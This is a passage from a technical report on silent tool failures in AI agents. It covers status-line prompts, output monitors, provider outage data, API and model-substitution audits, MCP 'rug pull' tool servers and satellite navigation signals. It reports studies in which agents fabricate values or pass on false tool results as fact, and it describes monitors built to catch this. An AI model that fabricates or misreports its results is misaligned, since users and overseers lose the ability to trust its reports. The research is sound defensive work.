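The most effective instruction in these studies required little of the model. Sethi and colleagues told it to begin each answer with a status line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model had to write FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, including when the value was empty, redacted or unreadable.

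This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Answers improved on 92 of the 688 questions and worsened on one. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a status to report, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an accepted alternative to giving an answer. The line also helped when used with the three frameworks' own instructions, although 3.6% to 6.1% of answers remained dishonest.

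Ordinary software can read the status line, so the courier's harness could stop a payment whenever the line contains FAILED. A missing status line is also a warning, since almost half of the answers without one contained a fabrication.

Every tool response in this benchmark was unusable, however, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. Before relying on the line, a developer should measure how often the model writes FAILED when the tool works. Most of the faults also left a visible trace, such as "#Zx!!" or an empty field. The line lets the model report faults it can see, but half a sales table may look normal.

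Other tests also found that instructions have a limited effect. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. The fabrication rate fell from 15% to 6% when a file was locked, but went from 38% to 40% when data was partial. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each tool result, and they noticed no more faults than they had without it.

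Yang and colleagues tried more specific instructions on six models. The table shows how often the models still adopted plausible false results:

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If the result conflicts with what you know, look for other evidence | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
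| Tell the user about conflicting evidence | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge also made models doubt correct results, and their accuracy with a working search tool fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The instruction to look for other evidence did not cause this drop, so Yang and colleagues prefer it. But models that followed it still adopted most of the false search answers.

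Labels on the search results did little more. When the researchers marked every result as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% with a high-reliability label. A service also can't put a low-reliability label on errors it hasn't detected. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered adoption by less than five points.

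### Checks outside the model

Software can compare an agent's answer with what its tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that watches the agent once an error has appeared and checks its final answer in four steps:

1. Code takes the main figures from the answer and looks for them in the tools' output. If none of them appears there, it sends the answer back.
2. If the answer contains no figure that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
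3. For a total, an average or a count, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before step 1 rejects anything, so that a correct new total doesn't look like an invention.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

When the monitor rejects an answer, the agent can revise it once. The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version used a language model to judge whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code.

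On partial data, the monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In more than two-thirds of these runs it never acted, because no error had appeared. Its calculations couldn't help much either, because code that adds up the same half of the sales table gets the same incomplete sum.

Code can also check each tool result as it arrives. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derived simple rules from records of tools that were working properly. For example, a price must be above zero, and an order number in the response must match the one in the request. If a result breaks a rule, the program leaves it unchanged but adds the warning that the tool failed to give, along with a list of tools that could replace the faulty one.

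In a test on workflows like those in their main experiment, the rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.4% of good results. On ToolMaze, the recovery test that Woo and colleagues also used, four models completed 28.1% of tasks with these warnings and 10.9% without them. The warnings stopped helping the agents finish tasks when the researchers removed the list of other tools.

### When there is no second source

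Some dependencies have no substitute. For example, only the courier's bank has the balance of the courier's account. If the bank's tool returns the same false but plausible balance every time it is called, the agent cannot recover the true one, but it can still avoid stating the false one as fact. The ToolMaze result does not measure this because it counts only completed tasks, so a warning without an alternative tool may be more useful than that result implies.

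The status line works without a second source as long as the failure is visible. The agents in that experiment had no other way to get the answer, and almost all of them reported the failure honestly.

Rules about a single result need no second source either, but they catch only the faults their designers or training records cover. When Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modelled on the incidents Wu had described, detection fell to 46%. Such rules would flag a van whose satellite position jumps ten kilometres in a second, but they could miss spoofing that moves the position slowly.

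A model can use its own knowledge as a weak second source on familiar subjects. In the sub-agent test by Yang and colleagues, telling models to compare results with their prior knowledge cut their adoption of false claims about famous novels from 33.0% to 11.4%. The instruction made little difference for scientific papers published after the models' training, where adoption fell from 58.2% to 54.1%. A model is even less likely to have learned anything that would help it check a bank balance or today's traffic.

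An agent can also test a tool by asking it a question whose answer the agent already knows. In the arithmetic test, the code executor multiplied every number it printed by the same factor throughout a problem, so a program that printed the number 1 would have revealed the fault. The courier's agent could ask the map for the length of a route that the courier's vans drive every day. This check can expose a constant error, but it fails if only one new road is wrong or if someone falsifies only selected answers.

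If a service returns partial data but also reports the total number of rows, simple code can detect the gap without a second source. For example, the sales tool might report that the table has 500 rows but return only 250. The total has to come from the full table, because a count of the returned rows would show no gap.

If none of these checks applies, the agent can name its source and say that nobody has confirmed the figure. The dispatcher can then decide whether to act on it or phone the bank first.

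## Statistics on outages at model providers

How much the courier needs a backup model depends on how often its provider has outages and how long they last. Evidence comes from status pages, user complaints and internal incident records, each with its own bias.

Providers publish *status pages*, which list incidents and give an uptime percentage. The provider decides what counts as an incident and when to post it. Websites such as Downdetector count user complaints, which often arrive before the provider admits a problem. However, complaints also increase as a service gains users, even if it fails no more often. Internal incident records describe causes and repairs that outsiders never see, but each set covers only one company.

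Outage counts can differ widely between sources. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found 36 incidents on OpenAI's public list for July 2026 alone. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies on user reports, counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in the twelve months to September 3. OpenAI's list covers all its products and probably includes many faults that few users noticed.

Status pages can also report outages late. Outage.Report recorded a 24-minute ChatGPT outage on August 20 that OpenAI acknowledged 39 minutes after the first complaints. An agent that waited for the status page before switching providers would have switched only after the outage ended.

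### How often services fail and for how long

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to August 2024. They covered eight services and used two standard measures. *Time to recovery* runs from the moment the provider starts to investigate until it declares the incident resolved. *Time between failures* runs from the start of one incident to the start of the next. The table gives both for the five best-known services:

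| Service | Recovery, median | Recovery, mean | Between failures, median | Between failures, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 1.2 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.0 days | 5.6 days |
| ChatGPT | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 days | 4.0 days |
| Anthropic API | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.1 days | 5.2 days |
| Claude chatbot | 0.9 hours | 3.2 hours | 1.7 days | 4.8 days |
| Character.AI | 1.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.9 days | 8.7 days |

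The means are much higher than the medians because a few incidents lasted very long and failures came in clusters. Half of the OpenAI API's failures began within two days of the previous one, although the mean gap was almost six days. Anthropic's API had a shorter median recovery time than OpenAI's but a longer mean recovery time.

Three-quarters of OpenAI's incidents and 83% of Anthropic's ended within three hours, so a three-hour fallback for the courier would have covered most of them. Between 6% and 8% of incidents at each company lasted more than a day.

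Official recovery times also leave out the period before the provider begins to investigate. In a large ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024, complaints rose at about 17:30, OpenAI began to investigate at 17:56, and it declared the problem solved at 20:56. The recorded recovery time is three hours, but users had trouble for almost three and a half.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) has more recent data, covering 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied the personal assistant.) Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and one day, or one every 2.2 days. OpenAI had 175, or one every 3.8 days. Anthropic's lasted 2.8 hours on average and OpenAI's 5.1 hours. These averages leave out incidents shorter than an hour, so they aren't comparable with the table.

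To count incidents, Wu started with 8,189 reports and merged duplicates, such as the 35 hourly tickets that the Chinese company Moonshot opened during a single outage in July 2026.

AI models also fail more often than the courier's other dependencies. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 215 services from October 2025 to February 2026. AI services had the most incidents per service of any category, and payment services had the fewest. The payment company Stripe had an estimated uptime of 99.99%, or 53 minutes of downtime a year, compared with 99.76%, or 21 hours, for OpenAI. The data come from an API monitoring company, which gains if customers worry about outages, and the estimates rely on what each provider chose to publish.

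### What an uptime percentage means

Providers usually report uptime over the last 90 days, so each percentage point of downtime equals 21.6 hours. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API's uptime at about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April 2026 and judges this substandard for business use. That figure is close to the round 99% in the courier's earlier calculations. Later figures come from the status pages of Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, some as recorded by Notebookcheck on September 4.

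| Service | 90 days to (2026) | Uptime | Hours down | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | late April | 99.05% | 20.5 | Uptime Institute |
| Claude API | June 10 | 99.17% | 17.9 | Anthropic |
| Claude API | August 26 | 99.46% | 11.7 | Anthropic |
| Claude API | September 4 | 99.5% | 10.8 | Notebookcheck |
| OpenAI APIs | September 4 | 99.94% | 1.3 | Notebookcheck |
| OpenAI APIs | late November | 99.97% | 0.6 | OpenAI |
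| ChatGPT | September 4 | 99.64% | 7.8 | Notebookcheck |
| ChatGPT | late November | 99.26% | 16.0 | OpenAI |

The Claude API's downtime fell by almost half between April and September. The comparison uses four quarterly periods, but some overlap so heavily that it covers only about two separate quarters.

Uptime percentages can make a service look less reliable than most users find it. ChatGPT's overall figure in November was 99.26%, lower than the figure for any of its 16 parts, the lowest of which was 99.55% for its agent. The overall figure therefore seems to count all the time when any part was failing. Ordinary conversations were available 99.95% of the time, so someone who only chatted lost about one hour of service, compared with the 16 hours implied by the overall figure.

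The way a provider counts downtime can make its service look more reliable. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI counted only 30% of the length of a *partial outage*, which affects a fairly small share of users. In their data on the OpenAI API from February 2021 to August 2024, OpenAI had an open incident for about 1.9% of the time (165 hours a year) and recorded an outage for 0.42% (37 hours a year). The 30% weighting for partial outages reduced the outage figure to 0.18% (16 hours a year).

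The newer data show the same gap. The disruptions that Wu counted add up to more than 5% of the period at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although both companies report uptimes around 99% or higher. Most of these disruptions probably affected only some models or some customers. If the model that the courier's agent uses fails, the agent loses all service, while the provider's average uptime barely changes. The courier would learn more from its own log of failed calls than from that average.

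### Why complaints rose

Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, analysed US complaints from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, it defined a disruption day as one on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

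This definition favours services that were already large at the start. Claude received almost no complaints in early 2025, as ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes, which lowers its median for the whole period. In March 2026 Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day, so an average day that month would have counted as a disruption if its median was below 283. ChatGPT had some of the largest spikes in the data, but its usual level of complaints was so high that few days passed the threshold.

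Growth in use can't explain all of the complaints, because Anthropic's status page also showed poor uptime that spring. The complaints are good evidence that Claude had problems on many days in early 2026, but weak evidence that AI services as a whole became eight times less reliable in a year. They also can't show that Claude failed almost 20 times as often as ChatGPT.

### Do providers fail together?

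A second product from the same provider is a poor backup. Chu and colleagues found that Anthropic's API had an outage on 83% of the days when the Claude chatbot did. OpenAI's API had an outage on 49% of ChatGPT's outage days. Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services in the study in 72% of cases, while OpenAI's affected all four of its services in only 8%.

Outages at different providers looked much more independent. Anthropic's API had outages on 25 days, and OpenAI's API failed on only one of those days. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between providers' outages and concluded that customers can use one provider as a backup for another.

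Outages at different providers may not be independent. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of the 29 days when the Claude chatbot did, or 24%, compared with about 11% of all days, though 29 days are too few to tell whether the difference is due to chance. A link is plausible because incidents at both companies peak on weekdays and during working hours, probably because demand is highest then. Two providers may therefore fail together more often than the formula for independent services predicts, even if they share no equipment. But two outages on the same day may be hours apart, in which case a backup would still work.

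The data also end in August 2024, and providers have since signed many new deals for computing capacity. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of each other on September 3, 2026, though the outage record alone can't show whether the failures had a common cause.

### What breaks and what restores service

Providers rarely explain their failures in public. Chu and colleagues found that only 6% of incident reports included a later account of the cause, and Wu found that 95% of providers' reports gave no root cause. Among the model disruptions with a stated cause, 27% were caused by a problem at a cloud company the provider depended on, 20% by a new release or a changed setting, and 19% by a lack of capacity. These shares may be misleading, because providers may be more likely to give a cause when a supplier was at fault.

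Internal records are more complete. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. About 60% were failures of the *inference engine*, the software that loads a model and produces its answers. Most of these were timeouts or shortages of memory or other resources. Faulty machines and other infrastructure caused 20% of the incidents, wrong model settings 16%, and operating problems such as misconfigured alerts 4%.

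In 48% of the incidents, staff only monitored the system, because the fault was brief or the system recovered by itself. They changed code or settings in 28%, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and redirected traffic in 4%. In May 2025, a quarter of the incidents took about 49 hours or more from onset to mitigation, far longer than the typical times on public status pages. Since 96% of the incidents affected only one *endpoint*, the address at which customers reach a particular model, a tested second model from the same provider could help with many of them.

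In some timeouts, the customer-facing part of the system reported an error even though the engine went on to finish the request. Microsoft reduced such errors partly through *streaming*, in which the engine sends its answer piece by piece so that the connection stays active. After the change, one customer's timeouts fell from 2.72% to 0.47% of requests. This is a before-and-after comparison for a single customer, though Ranganathan and colleagues report similar improvements for others.

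*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also used Microsoft's records, from June 2020 to February 2024. It found a wider spread of causes for severe incidents: 27% infrastructure, 25% configuration, 22% code bugs, 14% incorrect use by customers and 13% operator error. The two studies sort causes differently and cover different years, so the shares can't show whether the causes changed.

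Both studies suggest that engineers restore service first and repair the underlying fault later. Chen and colleagues found that only 8% of incidents ended with a code fix, although bugs caused almost three times that share. Improvised measures, such as blocking a user who was overloading the system, ended 22%. Another 20% ended without intervention, and 15% ended when engineers went back to an earlier version. Incidents in AI services took 72% longer to mitigate than those in Microsoft's other cloud services.

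All 156 incidents in the study by Ranganathan and colleagues produced an error code. In the older data, 14.5% of severe incidents involved responses that looked successful but had bad content, such as gibberish caused by faulty chips. Automatic monitors often miss such problems, which helps explain why people reported 38% of all AI incidents in the older study, compared with 14% for other cloud services. Like public bug reports, both studies miss failures that nobody noticed.

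### Are customers prepared?

Outage records can't show how many customers could switch to another provider. Nordic APIs advises companies that rely on one model provider to keep a tested fallback from another, even if the switch isn't smooth. A survey of preparedness would have to ask when a company last ran real work on its second provider, because a company can pay for a backup without ever trying it.

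Wu offers indirect evidence from people who run automatic trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records every new program and every trade. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). An outage should hardly have slowed these developers if they all had a substitute ready. But Wu can't see which provider each developer used or who switched, and these traders may not resemble other customers.

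Programs already running kept trading at 99% of their usual rate during outages, because they don't call a language model for each trade. The courier could protect its routine work in a similar way by having the model write an ordinary route-planning program in advance. The courier would then need the model only for unusual problems, such as a lost parcel or a closed bridge.

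## Audits of whether APIs, models and tool servers deliver what they claim

Auditors send a service requests and compare the responses with a known answer or with the service's own documentation.

### Requests that an API ignores

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* gives the example of an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples match two conditions. The agent follows the documentation, which has one filter's name slightly wrong. The API ignores the unknown filter, counts every sample that meets the other condition and reports success, with nothing in the response to reveal the fault.

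To see how often this happens, the researchers sent each of 15 public research APIs a request without a filter, one with the correct filter, and two or three with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered total, while the other five rejected the wrong names with an error. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. The wildlife database iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error that would be much harder to notice.

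Software can catch such errors without knowing the right answer by testing an *invariant*, a property that every correct answer must have. Suppose the courier has 120 fragile parcels, of which 30 are late, and the agent asks how many are both fragile and late. The harness sends two more queries:

| Query | Working API | API that ignores the "late" filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile and late | 30 | 120 |
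| Fragile and not late | 90 | 120 |
| Fragile | 120 | 120 |

The first two counts must add up to the third. With a working API, 30 + 90 = 120. With the faulty one, 120 + 120 = 240, which does not match the third count, so the harness detects an error. But the counts would still add up if the API wrongly counted parcels held at customs as late in every query.

Two other checks are simpler. The harness can change a filter's value and test whether the count changes, which exposed 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. It can also compare each filter name with the API's published list and reject unknown names before sending the request.

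The researchers built these checks into a program called SilentGuard. If a count fails a check twice, SilentGuard withholds it from the agent. In tests with seven open-weight models and deliberately faulty services, the share of wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. With three versions of GPT-5.6, it fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. Accuracy on tasks without faults did not drop.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by having the agent decline to answer. With the open-weight models, correct answers during faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, and in almost all other runs the agent said that it could not determine the count. If a quarter of tasks met such a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 90% and 24.6% without it.

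When the agent was warned that a check had failed but was still shown the number, 70.1% of its answers were still wrong. This fits the laboratory finding that agents often pass on results they doubt. Also letting the agent answer "cannot be determined" cut the share of wrong answers to 18.2%, though this ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

The 1.7% applies to faults that the counting check can detect. On six types of fault that the researchers devised later, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell by half. The researchers also had the harness repair failed counts by calculating them another way, but in the same test it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

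On nine real APIs, with one filter misnamed in the documentation, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Agents recovered in this test because the harness rejected the wrong name and showed them the valid names. Checking names against the published list worked just as well on its own, so it is a sensible first step for developers.

### Rules that only a human reader can follow

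*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined commercial services from 27 vendors to find out which mistakes in requests produce an error. Requests that broke a machine-readable rule, such as a list of permitted values that software can check, produced an error in all 111 cases, but requests that broke a rule stated only in text written for people failed without an error in 44 of 61 cases.

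One service that searches for people by job accepts "vp" for vice presidents. When the researchers sent "vice_president", it reported success but returned no results, as if no such people existed. In another test, the documentation gave one example of a department name and left out the other accepted terms. Twelve models tried 88 times to search by department and never used an accepted term. When the researchers added the full list in machine-readable form, none of 89 attempts failed.

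The contrast between the two kinds of rule is weaker evidence about the vendors than it seems. All requests went through Monid, a company with which the researchers are affiliated, and Monid's software produced 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached a vendor. The result therefore shows that a checker in front of a service can enforce machine-readable rules. The courier could run such a checker in its own harness.

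### Where information disappears between tool and agent

Even when an API works as documented, information can disappear on its way to the agent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* audited 15 scientific tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that connects agents to research databases. Each tool reaches the agent through an API and a *wrapper*, the code that presents the API to the agent as a tool. The auditors ran 198 test cases and confirmed 91 failures, 52 of them in the API and 25 in the wrapper. They found losses in all four places:

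| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Database | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified protein under the name of the unmodified one. |
| API | The AMPSphere website shows how likely a molecule is to kill microbes, but its API leaves this out. |
| Wrapper | The BV-BRC API returns measures of a genome's quality, but the wrapper drops them. |
| Agent | The agent reads a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count, although the scale is logarithmic. |

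A truncated result can look complete after passing through these layers. EMDB, an archive of structures mapped by electron microscopy, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. If 10,000 entries match, the agent receives the first 1,000 with a success status. If the agent has no information about the limit, it may present them as all the matching structures, and a scientist may then conclude that a structure missing from the list doesn't exist. The auditors call this *silent amplification* because a harmless limit on page size becomes a false scientific claim.

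The auditors used an AI model to look for likely weak points and then wrote tests for them, so the 91 failures don't mean that 46% of ordinary requests fail. Many of the failures involve functions that a website has but its API lacks, and these gaps matter only if the agent claims to have used the functions. The auditors tested only one agent, which ran on a small Gemini model, and a different model might cause more or fewer failures.

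### Testing which model an API serves

A customer who pays for a particular AI model usually receives only text. To save money, the provider could answer with a cheaper model or with a compressed version of the right one. The customer can't detect this from a single answer, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solve this by comparing two sets of answers. One set comes from the API and the other from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. The test counts how many positions in two answers contain the same piece of text, and averages this over many pairs:

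difference = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the API set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API. If an answer from one set also matches an answer from the other in 20 positions on average, the difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0. If they match in only 14, it is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To check whether chance could produce a difference of 12, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often a difference at least that large appears.

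The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed, watermarked and similarly altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints that sold access to Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are now old, and a flag shows only that an endpoint's answers differed from the original model's, which can happen when a provider compresses a model or applies a setting incorrectly.

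### When only some answers come from another model

A provider that replaces only one answer in ten is harder to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this case:

1. The auditor sends ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. A trusted copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer is, compared with what it would typically write.
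3. The test adjusts for settings that an honest provider may choose, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are.
4. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
5. It flags the provider if this count is higher than honest settings would normally produce.

In one version with 200 prompts, the test flagged a provider if more than five answers stood out. If the provider replaces a tenth of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the other model, but many of them may look normal. The table shows the test's power when a provider sells Qwen3.8-27B and replaces 10% of its answers:

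| Replacement model | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows cover the same replacement model on two platforms. On its developer's platform, the test almost always missed the model, even when the model supplied a quarter of the answers. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a provider is honest.

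The test can also flag honest providers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 providers replace a tenth of their answers, and that the test detects 69% of them but also flags 5% of honest providers. It would catch about 35 dishonest providers and wrongly flag about 48 honest ones. Mei and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate below 1% for most of 26 honest endpoints, and at that rate the test would wrongly flag fewer than ten providers. But it flagged another endpoint, which openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, in 79% to 99% of audits. Repeating the test with new prompts reduces errors due to chance, but not errors caused by an unusual setting like this one.

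Running the test on 200 prompts costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes of computing. However, it and the test by Gao and colleagues need a trusted source of answers, and Mei and colleagues' test needs the model itself. Outsiders can download Qwen but not Claude or GPT-5.

A dishonest provider may also try to detect test questions and send only those to the model it claims to offer, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. For this reason, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The courier could use its own past requests as prompts, with customers' names removed.

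### Testing models that nobody can download

For closed models, auditors can use *fingerprinting*, which means sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the style and content of the answers with a library of answers from known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, and fingerprinted three of them. Researchers had used the 17 services in 187 academic papers.

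Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at the three services, and 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5, for example, most resembled the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B. The researchers also tried the method on six endpoints whose true models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of cases in which the model was as advertised and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 correctly labelled endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average, so false flags are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini resembled the larger GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

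Accuracy does not reliably identify a model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the fingerprint matched every time. The lower scores may have had another cause, such as a changed setting. In another case, an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score almost the same on a set of difficult science questions (44.6% and 42.9%) but differ on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%), so a buyer who tested only science might not have noticed.

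These results come from unofficial resellers, so they are weak evidence about buying directly from a developer. Legal middlemen can cause problems too. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which offer models from many developers through one API. They found undisclosed substitutions, lost context and charges that differed from the published prices.

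One of their tests is easy to copy. In a 25-message conversation, the user states a preference early on, changes it later, and at the end asks the model to repeat the current one. If the gateway has secretly cut the conversation to save money, the model may be unable to do so. A buyer can also count the *tokens*, the pieces of text that providers charge for, and compare the bill with the published price.

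### Substitutions, faults and declared downgrades

Bugs, as well as cheating by a provider, can make a model's answers worse. In August and early September 2025, many users complained about the quality of Claude's answers, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problem.

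One bug affected a small share of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its effect grew from August 29, according to the dates quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. A customer who tested the model once in early August could easily have missed the problem.

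In a later post, Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. The detailed account of the bugs makes this statement more credible, but outsiders can't confirm it by testing answers, because a test that detects a change in a model's output can't determine the provider's motive.

In a *declared downgrade*, the provider discloses that some customers or requests will get a weaker service. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that the model's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Customers can then decide whether to accept this. But an agent also needs to know which answers came from the weaker model, so that it can check them more carefully or pass the task to a person. The provider should therefore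 name the model in each response, since a general announcement doesn't identify the affected answers.

The courier needs a different remedy in each case. If the provider has secretly substituted a model, the courier may have grounds to end the contract. If a bug caused the change, the courier needs a quick repair and a list of the affected dates so that it can recheck old work. If the provider declares the downgrade, the courier can test its tasks on the weaker model in advance. In all three cases, regularly running a fixed set of prompts and keeping the answers helps. Gao and colleagues' test can also use an API's earlier answers as the trusted set, so the courier could detect a change in a closed model without having a copy of it.

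### Tool servers that change after approval

Tool servers pose a further risk because they can act on the user's behalf. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools. In that analysis, tools that change something outside the agent, such as by sending a message, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

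The largest of the security surveys considered here, *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), scanned the public code of 10,121 MCP servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible security problems. The researchers checked 150 of the reports and confirmed 124, or 83%. If those 150 are typical, most of the reports probably describe real weaknesses, meaning mistakes that an attacker could exploit. The survey doesn't show how many servers are malicious or how often attackers exploit these weaknesses.

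A server can also be harmless when the user approves it and become harmful later. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that earlier work had defined this attack, known as a *rug pull*, without measuring it on a large scale. A documented case is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the package's first 15 versions had worked as expected, but the next one secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. The emails still reached their recipients, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

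Four defences can limit this kind of attack, and the postmark-mcp case shows what each can do.

*Version pinning* means the user's system installs only the exact version someone has reviewed. It stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the software's files, and refuses any files with a different hash. Users who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have been safe until they chose to update. But pinning delays security fixes, and *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) already found many outdated servers. Pinning works best for software on the user's own computers, because the owner of a remotely run server can change its code at any time without the user seeing a new version.

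A *signed release* carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature shows who published the software and that nobody has altered it since, which protects users if an attacker replaces the files on a download site. Signing wouldn't have helped against postmark-mcp if the publisher had signed the harmful version too.

*Limited permissions* reduce the damage when the other defences fail. The courier's payment tool could have permission only to pay road tolls, up to a daily limit. An email tool must be able to send email, but the harness could block recipients that the user hasn't approved. To stop hidden copies, the block has to apply to the messages that leave the server, because the agent's request looks normal. Permissions also need checking in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* warns that tools that seem safe alone can be dangerous together, for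 example if one can read private files and another can upload them.

*Renewed approval* means that a changed tool stops working until a person has reviewed the change. The harness can compare each tool's name, description and settings with the approved versions. Jing and colleagues point out that the model reads a tool's description before using the tool, and that the description can influence its decisions. But a reviewer can't judge a change to a description that was unclear from the start. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites a study of 856 tools in which 56% of the descriptions did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

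Comparing descriptions also misses changes in the code behind them, as in the postmark-mcp case. For software the courier runs itself, any change in the hash should trigger a new review. For a remote server, the courier can only watch what the server does, for instance by checking the payments the server reports against the bank statement.

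## Field evidence on satellite navigation: jamming, spoofing and backup positioning

The courier can test a map company or a model provider by sending it requests, but a satellite receiver can only receive signals. These signals are very faint, and anyone with a transmitter nearby can drown them out or imitate them. Ships and aircraft have experienced both kinds of interference for years, so there is far more field data on manipulated navigation signals than on manipulated AI services.

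### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, to calculate its distance from the satellite. A signal that took 0.07 seconds has travelled 21,000 kilometres. A timing error of one microsecond, a millionth of a second, changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

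The cheap clock in a receiver can easily be wrong by more than that, but its error is the same for every satellite:

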